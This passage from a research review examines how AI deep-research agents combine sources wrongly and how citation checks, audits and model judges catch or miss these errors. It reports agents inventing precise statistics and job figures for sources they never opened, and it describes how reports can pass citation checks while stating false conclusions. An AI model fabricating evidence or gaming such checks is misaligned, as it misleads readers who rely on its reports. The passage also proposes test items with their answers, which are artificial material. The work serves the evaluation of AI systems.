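| Share of errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Share of errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

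AI-Q's recall of 58.7% doesn't mean that the other 41.3% of its claims were false. In one case, a researcher agent correctly linked a statement about Berkshire Hathaway's long-term holdings to the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator kept the statement and dropped the link. In another, the report attributed figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments to an OECD survey that didn't support them, although they appeared in other documents the researcher agent had read. MS-Agent's orchestrator sometimes cited the internal code of another agent's note, which is useless to a reader but isn't evidence against the claim. Such errors make a report harder to check but don't change whether its conclusions are true.

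The hallucinations also differ in kind. One AI-Q sentence described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, and two parts of the sentence had no basis in the orchestrator's input. Some of the same points do appear on the cited page, so the model may have reproduced them from its training data. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, by contrast, repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it. This is fabrication, so it isn't evidence about combining true statements.

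If the errors are spread evenly over the sentences that failed, hallucinations affected about 13% of AI-Q's citation-needing sentences and about 8% of MS-Agent's, so MS-Agent looks better despite having half the citation recall. But both figures are probably too low, because the tracing works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then omits the citation, the method records only the missing citation. This also inflates the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator. The 84.7% for AI-Q is the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and there may have been earlier ones.

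More seriously, the audit can miss false conclusions. The method tests only sentences that need a citation, and its instructions exempt summaries, conclusions and inferences from earlier statements. The exemption is sensible for a conclusion like "the shop is shut", which no single page states, but it also covers the false inference that the inspector shut the café. A report could cite one page for the closure and another for the inspector's visit, draw the false conclusion in a separate sentence, and score 100% on citation recall. Likewise, a report could cite two employees for each premise about the safety guard and then recommend buying it, and the method might never test the recommendation.

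### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on all 50 of the benchmark's English questions. The researcher agents' notes were the least reliable material in the system and the raw search extracts were the most reliable, so one change replaced the notes given to the orchestrator with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other kept the notes and added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

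| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Each change raised recall by about five points without hurting quality. The standard error on each recall figure is about four points, so gains this size could be due to chance, although testing every version on the same questions makes the comparison more reliable than those errors suggest. The evidence for the 6.5-point gain in precision from using extracts is somewhat stronger.

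When researcher agents pass on extracts, the orchestrator has to do the combining that they did before. Errors fell slightly despite this extra work, probably because GPT-5.2 now reads the original wording instead of a much weaker model's account of it. A system that used one strong model throughout might gain less. Extracts can also lose the context that gave them their meaning, a problem the audit measured at 3.8% in AI-Q.

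The added instruction seems to have improved the citations more than the content. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%. Because the orchestrator made fewer errors overall, both before and after the change roughly 9% of the sentences that needed a citation contained hallucinations. This estimate is rough because the earlier shares come from the smaller set of 20 questions, but it fits an instruction that mentions only citations.

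### Audits of commercial products

Outsiders can't inspect the notes that agents inside a commercial product pass to one another, so audits of these products compare the finished answer with its listed sources. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. A language model then judged whether each listed source supported each statement in the answer. A relevant statement counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources supported it.

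As of August 2025, the share of relevant statements that were unsupported in the products' deep research modes was 12.5% for GPT-5, 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for You.com, 90.2% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. In GPT-5's ordinary web search mode, the share was 58.9%. If both modes ran the same model, the system around it made a large difference, so the strength of the model is not the only factor.

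The measure comes closer to detecting unsupported synthesis than citation recall does, because it ignores where the citations are and checks only whether the sources contain the claim. But it checks sources one at a time, so a conclusion that requires combining them, such as "The shop is shut", would count as unsupported. It would therefore penalise a product that combined its sources well along with one that combined them badly. The audit also dropped about 15% of the links because their text was unavailable, so a statement that rested only on a paywalled article would count as unsupported too.

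The highest rates of unsupported statements deserve some suspicion. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements, but fewer than seven counted as relevant in the audit, and 97.5% of those had no support. Yet each answer had about six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate. Unless the averages are misleading, most of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements classified as irrelevant. Gemini's unsupported rate is based on about three relevant statements per answer, and the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The finding that many statements lacked support probably still holds, but the ranking of the products may be unreliable.

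Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked 168 debate questions with a slant built in, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided if it gave no statements for one of the two sides. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 94.8% for Copilot's. As with the medical answers that left out a dispute, no citation measure would detect this problem.

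*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity built from its own users' requests, grades reports on 100 tasks. Each task has a checklist of about 39 items, roughly half of which concern factual accuracy. Perplexity's own product came first with 70.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with web search at 59.8% and Gemini Deep Research at 59.0%. Anthropic has since reported 86.4% for one of its later models, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, though with a different model as the judge.

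A high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a report has no unsupported conclusions. An average checklist has 20.5 accuracy items, of which 20.1 reward the report for stating something the experts expected and 0.4 penalise it for an error. A report can therefore state every expected fact, add a false conclusion that nobody anticipated, and lose no accuracy points. Some checklists include a general penalty for unsupported claims, and others reward good synthesis across sources. But the published scores combine these items with all the others, so we can't use them to work out how often a product combined its sources wrongly.

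*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much narrower audit, which checked only whether cited web addresses exist. Across ten systems, between 3% and 13% of links probably never existed, since they didn't work and the Internet Archive had no copy. Deep research agents had a higher overall rate than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%), mostly because of Gemini's agent, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary search models.

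Broken links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, from 16.0% in GPT-5.1's case. But every link in the Space Force report could pass that check, so a product could eliminate broken links and still make the other kind of error as often as before.

### An audit that looks for bad synthesis

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) include a category for bad synthesis in their audit, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, which covers two open frameworks but no commercial products. They ran both frameworks on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 read the full record of each run, looking for *synthesis hallucination*, where a report contains claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support, and *contradiction neglect*, where the agent ignores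 a conflict between sources or leans too heavily on one of them.

| Reports with the error, out of 100 | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Contradiction neglect | 10 | 23 |
| Both | 9 | 18 |
| Drifting from the task | 51 | 7 |

Yu and colleagues' counts don't support their suggestion that neglected contradictions and unsupported claims compound one another especially in Step Deep Research. Unsupported claims appear in 18 of that framework's 23 reports with a neglected contradiction (78%), about the same as the 80% for all its reports. The counts show a link only in Open Deep Research, and the sample there is too small to settle the matter: nine of ten reports with a neglected contradiction also contained unsupported claims, compared with 25% overall.

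The name "synthesis hallucination" also suggests more than the category measures. In the published example, an agent was asked whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year could measurably affect its region. It attributed exact job and income figures to several reports that it had failed to open. The agent invented these figures to fill a gap in the evidence, so the example resembles TrajectoryKit's statistics more than the café case.

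The same example includes an alleged contradiction that may not be one. The report quoted two rates, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, and estimated 1,560 jobs for the airport. GPT-5, the judge, flagged this because neither rate gives 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats. But the question concerned 500,000 *passengers*, and about half of an airport's passengers are arriving. If 250,000 people depart on planes that are 80% full, there are 312,500 departing seats, which gives about 1,562 jobs at 0.005 jobs per seat. The agent should still have explained why it chose the lower rate. If this reconstruction is right, however, the judge itself made a route (c) mistake by treating passengers as seats.

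Two sentences from earlier examples, "the inspector shut the café" (unsupported) and "the shop is shut" (well supported), illustrate how these audits differ. Going by the published definitions, the audits would treat them as follows.

| Audit | "The inspector shut the café" | "The shop is shut" |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Error, unless exempt as an inference | Accepted if it cites both pages, or exempt |
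| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Error | Also an error |
| *DRACO* | Error only if the checklist covers it | Credit only if the checklist includes it |
| Yu and colleagues | Error, in the same category as inventions | Accepted |
| Rao and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |

None of them reports a separate rate for false or unsupported conclusions drawn from accurate statements, so that rate is unknown for current commercial products. The figures of 12.5% or 97.5% for unsupported statements can't be used to estimate it.

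### Errors that ended in court

A false statement in an AI search summary doesn't reveal how the system arrived at it, so lawsuits over these summaries are hard to use as examples. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over a summary that, according to the claim, falsely described MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac ended the suit in July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court will rule on what went wrong.

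Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a pending American case brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not say so. According to the complaint, a summary still said he was in prison in June 2026. The allegations are unproven, and the case does not establish what caused the error. An obvious explanation would be that the model confused Keene with someone else in the same story, but it may also have made the claim up.

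Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that the accusations "are not even made in the search results". This is route (c), the same mistake as in the example of the patient with two Dr Patels.

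The finding comes from a temporary injunction, which Google plans to appeal. The company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. It may be right, since one case can't show that such errors are common. Google also argued that users know these summaries can be unreliable and can check the links. The court rejected this defence because the summary was self-contained and confident, and didn't indicate that another reading was possible. It even included warnings about the supposed scam and advice for its victims.

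The fact that no source had made the accusation affected who was responsible for it. German courts had treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly liable because they help people find what others have written. The Munich court held that the overviews contained new statements by Google. It reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the websites had said nothing false about them and Google would have disclaimed responsibility for what its system produced from those websites.

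The court also said that Google could compare its summaries with their source pages. A check that looked only for the accusation would find it on a page about the other company and approve the summary. To catch the error, the check would have to establish which company each page was about, as the successful check in the study of misattributed drug trials did for drugs.

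## Tests: what checks on citations and support catch and miss

A report can pass the standard citation checks and still mix up the people its sources describe. Suppose that software at the medical practice with two Dr Patels answers the patient in three sentences:

| Sentence | Source cited |
|---|---|
| Dr Patel has the test results. | First receptionist's note |
| Dr Patel is away until Monday. | Second receptionist's note |
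| The doctor who has the results is away until Monday. | Both notes |

Both notes are true, but the doctor with the results is at work.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) defines the two usual measures. To compute citation recall, a program joins the passages that a sentence cites and uses an entailment model (a model trained to predict whether one text implies another) to check whether they imply the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and recall is the average score. In the Dr Patel example, the first two sentences score 1 because they repeat their notes. The third also scores 1, because the two notes together imply it if "Dr Patel" is the same person in both, so recall is 100%.

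Citation precision tests each citation on a supported sentence. A citation fails if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without it. Neither note alone implies the third sentence, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both pass. All four citations pass, so precision is also 100%.

Checking each sentence against one source at a time would reject the third sentence, but only because neither note contains the whole conclusion. As in the audit of commercial products, this check would also reject a valid conclusion, here that the shop is shut. Checking against both notes together would accept both conclusions.

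The 2023 paper says that high recall implies a "well-supported and truthful answer", which is too strong. In practice, it scores correctness separately, by comparing answers with reference answers. That would catch the mistake about Dr Patel only if someone had already worked out the right answer.

| Final sentence | True? | One source at a time | Cited passages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is shut. | Yes | Fails | Passes |
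| The doctor who has the results is away. | No | Fails | Passes |
| The inspector shut the café. | No | Fails | Fails |
| The company should buy the safety guard. | Perhaps not | Fails | Passes |

The recommendation passes the guard because the passages cited for its three premises together imply it. A checker given only those passages can't detect that all three employees opposed the purchase. Giving it their full statements creates another problem, because the statements contradict one another and, in classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion. The checker therefore has to look for contradictions before it tests for entailment.

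The joint check catches the false claim about the café only if the report states it explicitly. A sentence that just mentions the closure and the inspector's visit together passes every check.

Averaging can also hide an unsupported conclusion. If a report has 40 sentences and only its conclusion lacks support, its recall is 97.5%, even if the conclusion is the only sentence the user reads. Scoring the conclusion separately would show the problem.

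The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems, checks each sentence of an answer against the document it cites. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample answer about sport and society. The body of the answer cites six documents, but the last sentence, which draws "these interwoven factors" together, cites only a seventh. The check can establish whether the seventh document contains that summary, but not whether the rest of the answer justifies it.

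Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found that errors in a journalistic task tended to occur where the tools connected or interpreted the sources. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about collections of up to 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained unsupported material, but few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added an interpretation or stated a senator's opinion as fact. A lenient checker could miss an opinion stated as fact because the cited page does contain the words. One person labelled all the answers, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

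### Do the judges agree with people?

Language models now do most of the checking of whether a passage supports a sentence. Studies of how well they do it give very different results.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 submissions. GPT-4o and the judges gave the same support label 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch, and 72% when they edited the model's labels. Seeing the model's labels first may have influenced the judges. But the judges weren't always right either. A second person who reviewed disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge.

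The disagreements mainly concerned *partial support*, where a passage establishes some of a sentence but not all of it. This is a serious weakness when checking combined conclusions, because each source often supplies only one premise. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark whose precision score accepts partial support but whose recall score requires full support. A citation could therefore pass the precision test by supporting only half of a false conclusion.

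In Hwang and colleagues' most closely matched comparison, the model judge agreed with experts 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision, and was usually more lenient than they were.

Agreement is higher when the judge has less to read. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model each checked 70 clinical claims, each against a single quotation. The model agreed with one person on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. Whenever the model disagreed with a person, the model was stricter. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also reports high agreement on five tasks that classify citation failures, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

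Some model judges are too lenient and others are too strict, so the choice of judge can change a published result severalfold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations they marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

On 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o was stricter, rejecting 92% of the unsupported claims but accepting only 46% of the supported ones. A high rate of "unsupported" citations can therefore result from a bad report or a strict checker. When Goo and colleagues compared three checkers on 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

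They also tried to guarantee a minimum catch rate by using examples people had already labelled to set the threshold for flagging a citation. If future errors resemble those examples, the method will catch at least the chosen share of them on average. But a threshold that caught 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of harder ones, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. False conclusions from true sources probably belong to the harder group. Setting the threshold on harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more good citations.

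### Claims that depend on several facts

A model can verify the most obvious part of a claim and miss an error in how the parts fit together. Suppose 40 of 200 patients who took a drug felt sick, compared with 30 of 100 who took a placebo. A report says that 40 patients on the drug felt sick, so sickness was more common with the drug than with the placebo. The count is right, but the comparison is wrong because the rate was 20% with the drug and 30% with the placebo.

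Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested eight proprietary models on claims with this kind of flaw, using clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. Every model rejected fewer of these claims than of ordinary false claims:

| Model and material | Ordinary false claims rejected | Wrongly combined claims rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, clinical trials | 94.1% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
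| GPT-5.4, charts | 92.5% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, clinical trials | 86.6% | 73.9% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, charts | 87.3% | 60.6% | 75.6% |

The last column matters because a model can catch more false claims by rejecting more claims overall. GPT-5.4 rejected most of the wrongly combined claims about charts, but also 44% of the true ones. These percentages may not apply to the stronger models that have appeared since.

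Liu and colleagues then looked for where the models failed. Listing the relevant facts separately didn't help consistently, but explaining how they fitted together did. The models apparently failed to combine facts they already had. When told to break each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part, Gemini 3.0 Flash became stricter with both true and false claims, but not much better at telling them apart.

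All the evidence for each claim came from a single source. Combining several documents is probably harder, because names, dates and definitions must also be matched. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tests joint support by asking models whether several sources together support a fact and whether each source supports it alone. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed support and false acceptance. The score covers both kinds of question, so it doesn't isolate performance on facts that need several sources.

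### Why nine judges are worth about two

One way to try to compensate for an unreliable judge is to use a panel of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

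The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

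At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to avoid correlated errors, because the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

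Ambiguity can't explain most of the effect, though some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, but on those clearer pairs the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task with fixed answers, it was worth 2.0. Kohli did not test citation checks, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

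Shared errors are also a problem when models produce the reference labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) took its labels from six model judges, so if a tested model made the same mistakes as those judges, its mistakes would be scored as correct.

Nine judges could all make the same mistake about Dr Patel, because they would all see the same name twice. Asking them a more specific question would help more than adding another vote. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tell a model to check identity, dates and attribution against the original claim. They also let the model mark a passage as establishing one needed premise, so that several passages can support a claim together. This second instruction would preserve the conclusion about the shop. But if neither receptionist gives a first name, careful reading can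 at most show that the doctor's identity is uncertain, and someone has to consult the staff list to settle it.

### Recording how each claim was reached

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents keep a graph connecting every claim to its evidence. The graph records each source's link, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval, as well as each reasoning step and the model that produced it. Labelled connections show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. In the café example, a reviewer could use the graph to find the step where "an inspector visited the street" became "the inspector shut the café".

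Four measures would assess the record:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source implies the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The soundness measure has the same weakness as checking one source at a time. The report about Dr Patel has four claim–source pairs. The two pairs for the simple statements pass and the two for the conclusion fail, so the report scores 50%. A report that gives the shop's rule, the weather and the valid conclusion also scores 50%. Scoring each reasoning step against all its inputs would at least let the conclusion about the shop pass.

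Contradiction transparency counts conflicts between pairs of sources, so it would miss a conflict among three sources when any two of them are consistent. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. That could favor an agent that leaves out necessary steps, since its claims would seem easier to audit.

The paper's evidence is a worked example, not an experiment. In it, a system without explicit reasoning scores badly and a transparent one scores 100% on coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency. The example shows how to calculate the scores, but not whether a real agent would record its reasoning accurately or whether reviewers would find more errors.

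### What Wikipedia's rule would cost

Wikipedia's no original research policy bans most such reasoning, so editors don't have to judge it. Its April 2024 wording forbids them even to "imply" a conclusion that no source explicitly states, which rules out the sentence that only puts the café's closure next to the inspector's visit. The rule also applies to combining different parts of a single source, so it would cover conclusions like those in Liu and colleagues' tests.

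Besides routine calculations, the policy permits faithful translation and straightforward readings of maps and charts. Editors must agree that the calculations and readings are correct and meaningfully reflect the sources. The policy also warns against comparing statistics based on different methods.

Even a permitted calculation can go wrong if the sources describe different people. Subtracting 1936 from 1970 correctly gives 34, but the birth year and the death year belong to two different men named Dick Hanley, so 34 is not the age at which either man died.

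The policy's longest example shows how much a research agent would lose by following it. In it, Smith accuses Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book. An editor adds to the article that this doesn't meet the definition of plagiarism in Harvard's writing manual. The policy forbids the addition unless a reliable source has made the same argument about Smith and Jones.

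People often want a research agent to apply a general rule to a particular case, as that editor did. A homeowner may ask whether planning regulations allow a specific extension that no published source has discussed. Under Wikipedia's rule, the agent could quote the regulations and the extension's measurements but couldn't answer the question.

A less restrictive rule would let the agent draw the conclusion if it lists the premises and labels the conclusion as its own inference. Wikipedia allows some reasoning of this kind on the talk pages where editors discuss articles, because the policy doesn't apply there. With a label, readers know which sentence to check, though the label doesn't make the inference valid.

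### Test items with known answers

Test designers can avoid much of the disagreement among judges by writing the documents themselves and deciding in advance what the documents establish. The items below are proposals, and the last column lists related published tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Documents | Correct answer | Failure | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority conflict | A expects a dry summer and therefore water rationing. B expects a dry summer but says it won't cause rationing. C says a dry summer would cause rationing but expects rain. | Two of the three expect no rationing, for different reasons. | "Most sources expect a dry summer, which will bring rationing." | – |
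| Conclusion every source rejects | A grant has three requirements. Three assessors each find a different one unmet, and all reject the application. | All three reject it but disagree about why. | "The assessors found that the applicant qualifies." | – |
| Removing one source | A museum lends only to galleries with humidity control. Harbour Gallery has none. A third page lists ticket prices. | Harbour Gallery can't borrow from the museum. | The answer stays the same without the page about Harbour Gallery, or changes without the price list. | – |
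| Same name | The two notes about Dr Patel, and a staff list with two Dr Patels. | The notes don't show whether the doctor with the results is away. | "The doctor with the results is away." | Chiang and Lee: biographies of people who share a name |
| Mismatched dates | A 2022 page names Ana Ruiz as mayor. A 2026 page says the mayor will open a library. | The mayor will open it, but the pages don't say who is mayor in 2026. | "Ana Ruiz will open the library." | Yang and colleagues: outdated statements |
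| Valid chain | Every Ashby resident has a library card. Card-holders enter the museum free. Lena lives in Ashby. | Lena can enter the museum free. | "The sources don't say." | Hu and colleagues: chains of linked facts |

The wording of a question can change the right answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Repeating that name is correct if the question is who held the office according to the document, but wrong if the question is who holds it today. The item about the mayor should therefore specify 2026.

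On the grant item, an agent should be penalised only for misreporting what the assessors found. It could reasonably add that their disagreement leaves some chance that the applicant qualifies, as long as it presents this as its own inference.

To test the effect of removing a source, the designer has to run the whole system again without that page. Measuring citation precision only involves removing a citation from a finished answer, so it can't show whether the system would have reached the same conclusion without the page. The designer should also invent the names and facts in the test, because a model may be able to answer a question about a real museum from its training data.

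Each trap should have a matching version in which the conclusion does follow. For the Patel item, that version has only one Dr Patel on the staff list. For the mayor item, it has a 2026 page that names Ana Ruiz. A system earns a point only if it gets both versions right. A system that always combines its sources, or never does, therefore scores zero, while one that guesses randomly between two answers scores 25% on average.

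Scoring then means answering narrow questions, such as whether the report says that Ana Ruiz will open the library. A model can answer these more reliably than it can rate how well a report is supported overall, and a person can quickly check a sample of the answers.

The number of items limits how much a perfect score can prove. If a system makes no mistakes on 60 independent items, its true error rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 independent items with no mistakes. Rewording the Patel item 60 times wouldn't produce 60 independent items.

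The designer should run each item twice, once with the documents supplied directly and once with them hidden in a larger collection that the agent has to search. A model that handles the staff list correctly when given the list may still fail if another agent's summary leaves it out.
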